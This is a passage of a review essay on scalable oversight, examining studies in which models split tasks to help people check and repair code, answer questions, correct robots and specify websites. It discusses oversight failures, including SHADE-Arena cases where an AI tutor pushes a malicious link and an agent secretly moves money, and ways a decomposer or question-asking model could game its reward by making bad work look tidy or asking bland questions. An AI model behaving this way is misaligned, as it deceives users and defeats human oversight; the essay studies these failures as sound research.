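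People could grade the repaired work instead, but they may approve work that is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points to tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Suppose a split makes a poor policy report look orderly. After five minutes of light editing, a grader raises the report's score from 0.4 to 0.9, although its real quality is still 0.4. Over 30 minutes, the split's recorded assistive value would be 24.5, the same as split C's, when it should be 12, and a decomposer trained on such scores would learn to make bad work look tidy.

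This could still happen on a smaller scale if the tests missed some errors. Wen and colleagues did not use problems chosen for subtle errors that people tend to overlook, and they list this as a limitation.

One way to train a model to find errors is to have people insert them deliberately. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program, knowing what a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning.

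McAleese and colleagues found that critics did much worse when trained only on ratings of unaltered code, without planted bugs. The researchers suspect this was because raters agreed with each other less when they had no known bug to refer to. This supports the objection that feedback is much less useful without something reliable to check it against.

A similar method might work for splits. A researcher could plant a false step in an otherwise sound policy report, then measure how quickly people find and correct it with different splits. This would check each split's assistive value, at least for that error. But researchers can't plant kinds of errors that nobody has thought of, and the errors they do plant may not resemble the ones models make. In the CriticGPT study, the inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average than bugs that raters had found in ChatGPT's ordinary output.

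### Does skill at splitting carry over?

Another reply to the objection is that the decomposer could train on tasks that are easy to check and then work on tasks that are harder to check. Some of the ways it learned to split tasks seem general. For example, listing special cases separately could help someone check a contract as well as a program.

The most direct evidence comes from Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, who distilled the splitting of questions from GPT-3.5-turbo into a smaller model, Vicuna-13B. GPT-3.5-turbo divided each question into at most three subquestions, and the researchers kept the splits that led it to the right answer. They used two sets of questions: GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, and DROP, which tests reading comprehension. They then tried each trained decomposer on the set it had not seen, with GPT-3.5-turbo answering the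 subquestions:

| Decomposer | Score on DROP | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, untrained | 47.1 | 62.9 |
| Vicuna-13B, trained on the other set | 51.1 | 63.2 |
| Vicuna-13B, trained on the same set | 58.0 | 67.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.7 | 65.1 |

One DROP question asks how many field goals two football teams kicked in the first half. The untrained model produced subquestions about which teams had played and who was leading at the end. The model trained only on maths produced subquestions about how many field goals each team kicked in the first half, which is what the solver needs.

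Wu, Bai and colleagues conclude that the skill generalizes well, because the transferred decomposers scored only 2 to 5 points below GPT-3.5-turbo. The gains over the untrained model are less encouraging. Training on maths improved the DROP score by about a third as much as training on DROP did, and training on DROP improved the GSM8K score by only 0.2 points.

Skill at answering subquestions transferred far worse. A Vicuna-13B solver trained on GSM8K scored 8.0 on DROP, and one trained on DROP scored 11.3 on GSM8K. Without this training, the model scored 21.3 on DROP and 28.1 on GSM8K. Splitting questions therefore seems to transfer better than answering them, but both datasets have known answers, the feedback came from those answers rather than from people, and no person used the splits.

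Examples in a prompt may generalise to new kinds of task less well than training does. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that examples of splitting maths problems did not teach models to split common-sense questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" This matters for the method of Wen and colleagues, whose main system learned only from examples in its prompt. Current models are much better at following examples than those of 2022, so this limit may be weaker now.

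CriticGPT offers some evidence from a different kind of assistance. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless.

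The gap suggests that a critic trained mainly on code can help people find errors elsewhere. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have accepted convincing but wrong critiques, since CriticGPT sometimes reports bugs that don't exist.

More recent evidence on training in general is less favourable. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Training on open-ended chat with a reward model improved maths almost as much as training on maths with an automatic checker. But models trained with the checker soon stopped improving on open-ended tasks, whichever prompts they practised on. The reply to the objection depends on transfer from checkable to open-ended tasks, which was the weaker direction. The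 experiments used small models that answered whole questions without extended reasoning, so the result may not hold for a model that learns to split tasks.

Some tasks may also need a different kind of split. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten studies that all suggest a new AI system is safe but share an assumption. A decomposer trained on programs would probably make each study a separate subtask, since isolating the parts of a program helps people repair it. This makes each study easier to check but can hide the shared assumption. If each study has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million when their errors are independent, but 20% when the errors all come from the shared assumption. A good split would include a subtask about that assumption, but repairing contest programs does little to teach a decomposer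 to include one.

None of these experiments trains a decomposer on people's repairs in one field and measures whether it helps people in another. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes using tasks that experts can check but non-experts cannot, which would suit such a test. For example, a decomposer could learn from program repairs and then split flawed summaries of medical research for people with no medical training to correct. Doctors would later grade saved versions of each summary, and their grades would replace the unit tests in the formula. The repairers would have no test results to guide them, as in real work that is hard to check. Good results would still not show that the splits help on tasks that even experts cannot grade.

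## Do learned splits help people more than heuristic ones?

Wen and colleagues compared their learned splits with three alternatives. The first was GPT-4's original program, with no split. The second used a fixed rule to move each loop and if-statement into its own function, and GPT-4 then described what each function did. The third was a prompted split, in which GPT-4 divided the program by following examples the researchers had written.

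GPT-4 also produced the learned splits, but its prompts included the five pairs of splits and critiques. All three kinds of split had to leave the program's outputs unchanged.

### A rule that makes code simple

The rule has a rationale in software engineering. In 1976, Thomas McCabe proposed a measure called cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. In ordinary code, the count is one plus the number of places where the program can go either of two ways, such as a loop or an if-statement. This function counts the even numbers in a list:

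```
def count_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total = total + 1
    return total
```

Its complexity is 3, because it has one loop and one if-statement. An empty list skips the loop, an odd number enters the loop but fails the test, and an even number passes the test. The rule would separate the loop from the if-statement:

```
def count_even(numbers):
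    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = add_if_even(n, total)
    return total

def add_if_even(n, total):
    if n % 2 == 0:
        total = total + 1
    return total
```

Each function now has a complexity of 2. But the program makes the same decisions as before, and someone looking for an error has to follow the running total from one function into the other.

The rule did what it was meant to do. These are the figures for the APPS programs:

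| Version | Functions per program | Average complexity of a function | Highest complexity in any program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.4 | 5.5 | 17 |
| Rule | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Prompted split | 2.8 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Learned split | 3.1 | 2.4 | 10 |

Wen and colleagues report that the rule did not help people effectively and that the learned splits worked better, although the rule should have helped most if people mainly needed simple functions. They also checked whether complexity could predict which of two splits would have the higher assistive value. Picking the less complex split was right 48.4% of the time, which is about chance.

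A likely reason is that the measure counts branches without regard to what the code is for. Someone repairing the pirate program wants to check the test for impossible games as a single unit, whether it takes one branch or five. The complaint that the program's worse split followed the code's syntax would apply to nearly every split the rule makes.

### What people achieved with learned splits

For the human study, Wen and colleagues drew 30 problems at random from those GPT-4 had failed. They assigned them at random to the 11 experts and 19 non-experts, and replaced any problem a person had seen before.

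With no split, experts fully repaired 17 of the 30 programs (56.7%) and non-experts repaired 9 (30%). With the learned splits, experts repaired 27 (90%) and non-experts repaired 19 (63.3%). The 33.3% improvement in the paper's summary is each group's gain of ten programs as a share of all 30. Relative to having no split, non-experts repaired more than twice as many programs and experts about 60% more.

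People also worked faster with the learned splits. Non-experts took 12 minutes to get the programs to pass 68% of the tests on average, compared with 40 minutes without a split. Experts were 2.4 times as fast. These are times to reach a partial result, so they don't show how much sooner people had a working program.

Non-experts with the learned splits repaired 19 programs, about as many as the 17 that experts repaired without them. Scalable oversight needs methods that help non-experts in this way.

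The splits helped a lot on hard problems but little on easy ones. Wen and colleagues classed a problem as easy if non-experts took less than 25 minutes to repair the program and hard if they took more than 40. If the researchers used repair times from the condition with no split, this comparison exaggerates the difference. Some problems would count as hard only because a slow person happened to get them, and the next person would probably have been faster with or without a split.

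### How much of the gain came from human feedback?

The gain of ten programs is relative to unsplit programs, so it combines the benefit of splitting a program at all with the benefit of splitting it well. It may also include the benefit of documentation, because each split program came with a written description of every function, while most of the unsplit programs had no functions to describe.

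The comparisons with the rule and the prompted split are fairer, because those versions had functions and descriptions too. Wen and colleagues report that people worked faster and produced better repairs with the learned splits than with either. But the significance tests they describe and the figures they emphasize compare the learned splits with no split. Whether to collect human feedback depends on how much the learned splits improve on the prompted split, and the study gives much less support for the size of that improvement.

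Even that comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback, because learned splits also went through critique, rewriting and ranking, which prompted splits did not. Some of the improvement might have appeared if GPT-4 had gone through the same steps with critiques the researchers made up. Wen and colleagues did not test this.

Their tests of the rank model give a better idea of what the feedback contributed. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo pairs of splits and asked which split would have the higher assistive value, with and without examples drawn from people's repairs:

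| Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 66.7% | 78.1% |

The examples improved both models, by 8 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 11 for GPT-4. But GPT-4 without examples was more accurate than GPT-3.5-turbo with them, so switching to a better model helped at least as much as adding the feedback. A current model might write much better prompted splits than GPT-4 did, leaving less for human feedback to improve. But it might also learn more from the same feedback, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5-turbo.

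### GPT-4 as the repairer

Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4 take the programmers' place. It judged whether each of its own programs was correct, then tried to repair them. This test used 120 problems from APPS and 96 from Code-Contests, many more than the human study, and it allows a direct comparison of all four versions:

| Version | APPS: correct judgements | APPS: programs correct after repair | Code-Contests: correct judgements | Code-Contests: programs correct after repair |
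|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 10.2% | 18.3% | 26.7% | 6.3% |
| Rule | 30.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% | 7.3% |
| Prompted split | 32.7% | 19.2% | 53.1% | 8.3% |
| Learned split | 42.9% | 21.7% | 62.5% | 12.5% |

The learned splits did best on every measure, but the differences in repair amounted to only a few programs. On APPS, GPT-4 ended up with 26 correct programs using the learned splits, 23 using the prompted splits, 20 using the rule and 22 with no split. On Code-Contests, the corresponding figures were 12, 8, 7 and 6.

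GPT-4's repairs to the unsplit programs didn't change the total number that were correct. On APPS, fewer of the programs split by the rule were correct after its repairs than before. Splitting a program can do harm if the repairer misunderstands how the pieces fit together, but a difference of two programs is too small to show that this happened.

The judgements improved much more, and even the rule-based splits improved them a great deal. This might mean that splitting a program in almost any way helps a model notice errors, but that repairing them takes a good split. Or GPT-4 may just have become more likely to call any program wrong. Since most of the programs were wrong, that would raise its accuracy even if it could not tell good programs from bad ones. Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. One would also need to know how often GPT-4 rejected correct programs.

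The learned splits also helped a weaker model judge a stronger one's work. GPT-3.5-turbo judged 6.1% of GPT-4's APPS programs correctly without a split and 22.4% with a learned one, which is better than GPT-4 did on its own unsplit programs. This parallels the result for non-experts. But a model and a person can find different things hard about the same code, so these tests are only indirect evidence about which splits help people.

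### Limits of the programming study

The gain of ten problems for non-experts is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the sample has only 30 problems. A rough calculation that treats all the repairs as independent puts the gain between 3 and 17 problems. An advantage over the prompted splits would be harder to detect, because the same model produces both sets of splits and the difference between them is likely to be smaller.

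Few people also seem to have worked on each version. Every repair rate is a multiple of 1/30, as it would be if one person from each group had repaired each version of each program. Random assignment evens out differences between people over many problems, but 30 may be too few.

The reported times are hard to reconcile with the 30-minute stopping rule. Wen and colleagues write that experts spent at least 68 minutes to repair 56.7% of the programs and that non-experts spent at least 74 minutes to repair 30%. The 40 minutes that non-experts needed to reach 68% of the tests is also over the limit. Probably, people could stop after 30 minutes but did not have to.

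If so, the repair rates partly depend on when people gave up. A clear split might lead to more repairs because it makes a broken program look worth another half hour of work. That would still be useful, but it differs from making the error easier to find, and the benefit might disappear when everyone has a fixed amount of time for the job.

The study also leaves open whether beginners would benefit, and Wen and colleagues suggest testing novices and people who cannot program. It does not show how splits affect how well people find subtle errors. A clear split might expose such an error, or it might help hide the error by making the program look orderly.

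In September 2025, OpenAI reported that one of its systems had solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a leading contest for university teams. Someone with a broken contest program could now ask a model for a working one, so the study is no longer evidence about tasks that models cannot do. It still shows how much a solution's organization affects people's ability to check and repair it, which matters wherever people have to understand code that a model has written.

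### Splits that lose the question

Evidence from outside programming comes from prompted splits. In May 2026, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people and a model could answer questions better together than either could alone. One of their methods split each question into subtasks and divided these between the model, GPT-5-mini, and people recruited online:

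1. GPT-5-mini split the question into subtasks, answered each one and stated its confidence in each answer, from 0 to 1.
2. A person answered every subtask on which its confidence was below 0.8. They could also override the answers that it was more confident about.
3. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final answer to the original question.

A question produced about nine subtasks on average, of which fewer than two went to a person. The researchers used this method only on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence in its overall answer, since those were the ones where human help seemed most valuable. Their final test covered 122 questions. Several people answered each question, with separate groups working alone and with the splits, and the researchers counted the majority's answer:

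| Type of question | Questions | Right: people alone | Right: with a prompted split | Right: GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that take several searches | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Comprehension of long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
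| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

The factual questions are the best case for splitting. To find out who won the presidential election in the year a politician was born, someone can look up the birth year and then the election. People answered almost half of the subtasks for these questions, and the combined system beat both people alone and GPT-5-mini alone, though it beat people by only two questions out of 20.

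The gain on long stories is larger, but people contributed almost nothing to it. Only 0.5% of the subtasks for these questions went to a person, and the final score was the same as GPT-5-mini's, so the model was in effect answering the questions. The table shows that this works better than asking a person to read the story, but it doesn't show that the split helped a person.

The split seriously hurt performance on the science questions. Many of these questions require considering several constraints at once, so no part has a useful answer by itself. For some of them, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9, passed none to a person and still got the final answer wrong. On some of the logic puzzles, the split failed because it had subtasks for translating each character's statement into formal logic, but none for solving the puzzle.

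Results were worst on the deception tasks, in which people read a conversation or a record of an AI system's actions and decided whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, but none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and the split produced 14 subtasks about details such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, all of which GPT-5-mini answered itself.

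All 17 final answers were wrong. Guessing should get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the splits must have done more than remove useful information. GPT-5-mini probably combined its answers about gardening into a response that did not address the question. If so, the score of zero came from poorly combined answers as well as a bad split, and it does not show that the subtasks misled anyone into thinking the tutor was honest.

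People also had little opportunity to prevent the failure, because they filled in parts of a form and the model wrote the final answer. Someone who noticed the malicious link had no subtask in which to report it. In the programming study, the person had the whole program and produced the final version, so they could work around a poor split.

Without the deception questions, the splits led to 36 right answers out of 105, compared with 34 for people alone. This is no real difference, and the totals combine gains on some kinds of question with losses on others, each based on very few items. Xu and colleagues did not test a learned split or a fixed rule, so their results show how a prompted split can fail but not whether another kind would do better.

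### Keeping the question in view

In a later study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) changed the prompted method to keep the overall question from getting lost. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash state the overall objective before splitting a task and explain why each subtask was relevant to it. Gemini could also split unresolved subtasks further, and the person reviewed the final response instead of leaving it to the model.

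Splits did better on deception in the new study than in the May study. Both studies used SHADE-Arena, the dataset that includes the agent moving money. In the May study, the splits led to wrong answers on all six SHADE-Arena test questions. In the new one, people gave the right answer 68.6% of the time with splits, compared with 56.0% without them. Gemini alone scored 71.7%. Better prompting may not explain all of the improvement, because the new study also used a different model and procedure. Still, the improvement came without training a decomposer on feedback.

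Across all 3,957 questions in Shi and colleagues' study, which covered eight datasets, the majority's accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with the splits. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, which left about 200 fewer questions on which a person could have corrected the model. On the questions that Gemini got right, people's accuracy rose by 11.5 points.

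This pattern suggests that the splits led people towards the model's answers, right or wrong. On a cultural knowledge dataset, Gemini had already filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks, and in most sessions it had left none for the person to answer. One task asked people which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The last subtask repeated the original question by asking which reply was better overall, and Gemini had filled in its answer with 100% confidence. All three people who saw this chose Gemini's answer, while the three who worked without help all chose the other reply, which the user had preferred.

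The two groups of people being compared may have differed, because Shi and colleagues collected their answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to the studies at random. The May study's gain on multi-step factual questions also did not recur. With splits, the majority's accuracy on the same kind of question fell from 80.4% to 76.7%, although the May test had used only questions on which the model was unsure.

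Even so, the results show a problem that can't be seen in average accuracy. A split that raises people's overall score can still make them less useful if their job is to catch the model's mistakes. Assistive value would reveal this problem in a study like the programming one, because every program people received was wrong. If some solutions were right and others wrong, a decomposer could raise its average by making people more willing to accept the model's work.

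A fixed rule might work better than either prompted method for detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest showing people the whole conversation in order and asking at each stage whether that part seems suspicious. Like the book summarizer's split, this one would follow the order of the text, and every subtask would keep the original question. They have not tested this rule, but a learned decomposer for such tasks should have to beat it.

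## Can corrections and answers given during the work improve the split?

The repair times that Wen and colleagues used are available only after someone has worked with a finished split. People can also give feedback while the split is being made, by correcting the next subtask, answering questions about what they want, or editing a plan before a solver carries it out. This feedback can improve the current task as well as train the model. For instance, someone who noticed the gardening tutor's malicious link could have added the missing subtask.

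Robotics offers the clearest case of a decomposer whose weights changed because people corrected its choice of subtasks.

### Spoken corrections to a robot

In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) taught a two-armed robot to pack a bag, prepare trail mix and wipe sweets off a plate. Their system has two models. The decomposer uses recent camera images to choose a short instruction, such as "pick up the bag", and the solver turns that instruction into arm movements. The decomposer chooses again every four seconds, so it produces one subtask at a time and can react to what has just happened.

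Both models start by imitating recordings in which people operated the arms remotely and said aloud what they were about to do. The corrections come next:

1. The robot attempts the task, with the decomposer choosing the instructions.
2. When a person sees a mistake, they say "stop" and give an instruction of their own, such as "move to the left". The solver follows it in place of the decomposer's instruction.
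3. The system stores the person's instruction with the camera images from that moment. It also saves the two seconds before, because people take time to react.
4. The researchers fine-tune the decomposer on the original recordings and all the corrections so far, then return to step 1.

This is supervised fine-tuning, with people's instructions as the demonstrations. The solver's weights stay frozen, so if the robot later does better on its own, the improvement must come from the choice of subtasks.

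A correction also avoids much of the credit problem, because it specifies a better subtask for a particular moment. But the survey *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation* reports that a correction requires more knowledge of the task than a rating. The people who corrected this robot had no background in computer science or robotics research, but most people know how to pack a bag.

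The robot improved on all three tasks. The gains below are in percentage points, and each range covers the stages of a task:

| Task | Success before corrections | Gain with a person correcting live | Gain after training, with nobody helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | One item 65%, two items 20%, three items 0% | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Preparing trail mix | One ingredient 55%, two 35%, three 20% | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
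| Cleaning a plate | Plate and sponge ready 85%, plate clean 60% | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

The paper's introduction describes the second kind of gain as an increase "from 15% to 45%". This is a range of gains, but it is easy to misread as success rates before and after training. The robot never packed all three items before training, so its success rate on the whole bag task afterwards was between 20% and 45%. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so a gain of 15 points is three more successes.

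The training recordings already included small corrective instructions, but the decomposer rarely used them until it had learned from people's corrections. Afterwards it told the robot to "open the gripper wider" before trying again to grasp something, or to "wiggle" an object that had caught on the bag.

Shi, Hu and colleagues also tried a fixed rule and a prompted decomposer. The fixed rule, which was the best sequence of instructions they had seen the robot follow, scored up to 30 points lower than their own decomposer did before any corrections. A fixed sequence moves on to the next item even if the robot has just dropped the last one. The prompted decomposer was GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. They gave it a description of the task and a list of useful instructions, but it would tell the robot to lower its gripper when the gripper was already touching the table. A current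 model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

The live corrections give a rough upper limit on what a better decomposer could achieve with the same solver. The trained decomposer came fairly close to that limit, but even performance with live corrections was far from perfect, so Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from the solver. The training also treats every correction as the right answer, without checking whether it helped. Like the predictor in iterated amplification, the decomposer therefore has little chance of splitting tasks better than the people it copies.

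### Later robots

Several newer systems let people talk to a robot while it works, but they differ in what they train. Users of *Hi Robot* (2025) can interrupt it at any time to change what it does next. Its decomposer learned from synthetic requests that a model wrote to match recorded robot actions, rather than from these interruptions.

*π0.5* (2025), a model for household robots from Physical Intelligence, learned from people's spoken instructions. These instructions made up only about 11% of the examples used to teach it to choose subtasks in mobile tasks, but the system did significantly worse without them. This is useful evidence because the comparison removed only the spoken instructions from the training data.

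In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to carry out part of a gallbladder removal. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, outside the body and with no human help. Its decomposer produces an ordinary instruction, a corrective one, and a signal that determines which of the two the solver follows. According to the project page, however, many of the corrections came from staged recoveries, in which someone deliberately put the robot in a bad position and then demonstrated the way out. The robot learned from about 18,000 demonstrations in all, so the perfect score does not show how much spoken corrections contributed. Eight attempts are also too few to establish reliability, since a robot that succeeds 70% of the time would get eight in a row about 6% of the time.

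In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) used people's instructions to teach a robot tasks that were missing from its training data. For example, the robot could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single request, but it could follow a person's step-by-step instructions, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air ...". The researchers then trained a decomposer on these coaching sessions. It takes in the camera images, the overall task and the subtasks so far, and produces the next subtask. On five tasks, the robot performed roughly as well with the decomposer as with a live coach, and nobody had to demonstrate the arm movements.

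Here, a person teaches the model almost nothing except the split. This shows that a decomposer can learn a sequence of subtasks from someone who already knows a good one. It is weaker evidence about tasks where people would struggle to name the next step.

Other recent systems use coaching without training the decomposer's weights. In *CoachSI* (2026), a frozen model takes the human coach's place and picks each subtask. The researchers keep the successful attempts, replace the subtasks with the original request, and train the solver to do the whole task without a coach. As in iterated amplification, the split helps produce training data and is then discarded. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a person who sees the robot fail can tell it, for example, to grasp a cup from the top. The system records the advice as text in a file of skills and writes a new program for the robot.

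### A tree of questions

Unlike a robot's coach, someone who wants a website often can't see what should happen next, because they don't know which decisions the work involves. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) split the request into decisions and ask the user about them one at a time.

The system starts with a short request, such as one for a tool that monitors how fast a website loads around the world. It builds a tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, general requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and user experience. At each leaf, a model asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care", or "don't know" if they don't understand the matter. The system summarizes the answers, adds the summary to a running record of the user's preferences, and uses the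 record to revise the rest of the tree. When no leaves remain, another model turns the record into a requirements document for whoever builds the site.

The person therefore influences how the task is split without having to write or judge a split. For example, if they show no interest in user accounts, the system can drop later questions about passwords.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 37 real websites. For each site, a language model wrote a requirements document, which served as the user's hidden intention. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, played a user who wanted that site but began with only a vague request. A third model judged what share of the hidden requirements appeared in the document that came out. The researchers compared the tree with free dialogue and with coding tools that wrote a document from the request alone:

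| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free dialogue | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% improvement reported in the paper's summary is the gain over free dialogue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the lowest score in the table. The gain is about 19% over Gemini CLI and about 4% over Claude Code. Free dialogue is a weak baseline because it did worse than asking no questions with two of the three models.

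The 54% is also hard to reconcile with the scores for the five parts of the document. For Gemini, those scores average 0.403 with free dialogue and 0.528 with the tree, a gain of 31%. The overall score is meant to count all the requirements together, so it need not equal this average, but the difference is large enough to make the 54% doubtful.

Some of the benefit came from the form of the questions. When GPT-5 asked closed questions without the tree, the score on the core functions improved by 4.7%. A version that also kept a record of preferences and used a smaller model to revise the tree improved it by 11.7%. The larger gain suggests that the tree and the record matter, but this comparison doesn't separate their effects, so it is unclear how much revising the split contributed.

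The real-user test had only one participant, a non-expert who used the system on ten cases. The documents matched the intended ones better as the participant answered more questions. However, the test didn't compare the system with another method, and more answers would probably improve almost any document.

### Training the model that asks

Everything in that table comes from models without special training. Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to ask the questions. They first fine-tuned it on 700 examples and then used reinforcement learning, with this reward for each exchange:

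user reward = −(number of "don't care" answers) / (number of answers)

An exchange in which the user answers "don't care" to two of eight questions scores −0.25, and the best possible score is 0. The idea is that a user who keeps answering "don't care" is being asked questions that have little to do with what they want. The reward doesn't require a target document or an expert, so a developer could in principle collect it from ordinary use.

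A second version added what the researchers call an expert reward, although a language model supplied it. This reward compares the finished document with the hidden intention, and also checks whether each summary of the user's answers brings the record of preferences closer to it. Training covered only the first two parts of the document. The researchers tested the result in the set-up used for training, where Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the documents and o4-mini revised the tree, and in a new one where GPT-5 did both:

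| Training of the model that asks | Training set-up: all five parts | Training set-up: three untrained parts | GPT-5 set-up: all five parts | GPT-5 set-up: three untrained parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.527 | 0.500 | 0.616 | 0.606 |
| User reward | 0.536 | 0.487 | 0.629 | 0.614 |
| User and expert reward | 0.559 | 0.518 | 0.659 | 0.640 |

The gain from the user reward is small and may be smaller than it looks. Elsewhere the paper gives a score of 0.532 for the model with fine-tuning only, which matches the average of its scores on the five parts. If that score is correct, the user reward added only 0.004.

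Zhou and colleagues write that both rewards also helped on the untrained parts, but in the training set-up the user reward lowered the average on those parts from 0.500 to 0.487. It raised the average slightly when GPT-5 wrote the documents and revised the tree. Both changes are too small to show whether the skill carries over. The expert reward gave more consistent gains, but it requires a statement of what the user really wants, which is what the system is supposed to find out.

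The training changed only the model that asks the questions. The researchers suggest training the model that revises the tree next. Better questions can still lead to a better tree, because the revisions depend on the answers, but this is indirect evidence about learning to split tasks.

The users in training were also simulated. On a test set of 272 unfinished dialogues, the simulator used in training matched human answers 71% of the time, compared with 72% agreement between two human annotators. The simulator's accuracy is respectable for choosing between options, but the reward depends on how often users say "don't care", which varies greatly between simulators. The researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 for their earlier tests partly because Claude and GPT-5, when playing the user, would not say "don't care" or "don't know" as a non-expert might. A real user might say "don't care" out of boredom,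 or politely pick an option they have no opinion about.

### Agreeable questions

A model could exploit the user reward, which penalizes questions the user does not care about but gives no credit for learning anything. Suppose a user needs a command-line tool and has no interest in five other technical features. A model that asks about all six finds the requirement but scores −0.83 because it receives five "don't care" answers. A model that asks six bland questions, such as whether the site should load quickly, can score 0 without finding the requirement.

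A model could also easily score 0 by asking questions the user can't understand, because "Don't know" carries no penalty. Or it could mark one option in every question as recommended, so that an undecided user always has something to accept.

One of the real-user cases shows how little such an exchange can reveal. GPT-5, which had not been trained on this reward, asked three questions about the website-monitoring tool. The user answered "recommended" to two and chose global coverage for the third. The intended document called for a command-line tool and a way to connect other programs, but the finished document had neither. The exchange would still have earned the highest reward.

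Zhou and colleagues do not report that their trained model learned to do this, and the documents improved as the reward rose during training. The model also asked fewer questions as training went on, which the researchers interpret as greater efficiency. They may be right, since the scores did not fall overall. But the lower average on the untrained parts would also fit a model that had learned to avoid "don't care" answers more than to discover what users want. Counting the new requirements each answer reveals would help distinguish these explanations.

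Asking may also be a poor way to learn what someone wants. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) compares agents that question the user with agents that show the user concrete plans and note the reaction. Agents score higher when their final description allows more of the acceptable plans and excludes more of the unacceptable ones. Two methods built around showing plans scored 15.0 and 12.3, compared with 5.3 for a method that asks first and 3.5 for one that revises its description without the user. Questions barely changed which plans the agent considered. All of these scores are low, but the pattern is plausible, because a user who has never thought about a command-line tool may recognize the need for one on seeing a plan that leaves it out.

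### Edits to an agent's plan

Many agents now write a plan before they act, and some let users change it. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) recorded 24 edits over eight sessions in which people tried to correct a failing team of agents. Fourteen made instructions more specific, often because the agents' plan was too vague to carry out reliably. Others simplified a subtask or changed the plan. When one agent struggled to find the player with the most walks and report that player's at bats, the participant deleted the second half of the instruction. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), the plan is a diagram of linked steps that users can edit directly or by describing a change in words.

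Edits like these look like excellent training data. They directly concern the split, and they cost the developer almost nothing because people make them while doing their own work. A developer could train a decomposer to make the edited split more likely and the original less likely.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trains a model's weights on users' edits to its plans. The closest match is *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps people organize events and contact speakers. It prompts a language model to compare its plan with the user's edited version and briefly summarize the difference, for example that the user removed two people from a contact list but kept the faculty members. These summaries serve as a record of the user's preferences. They resemble the critiques in the programming study, except that the model must infer why the user made the change.

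Two other works address parts of this question. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites evidence that a system can reduce later editing by learning preferences from past edits. *Plans You Can Check* (2026) trains a planner for video editing on pairs of better and worse plans, but the pairs come from automatically replaying the editing commands, not from users' changes.

A plan that nobody changed may have been good, or the user may not have read it. Edits are also guesses about what will work, made before anyone has seen the result. The person who shortened the question about at bats made the subtask easier, but the agents still had to answer the second half at some point. A developer could run both versions of each plan and keep only the edits that led to better results. This requires a way to check the results. The repair study had unit tests, but most users of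 agents have no such check.

### Inspecting the steps and rewriting the program

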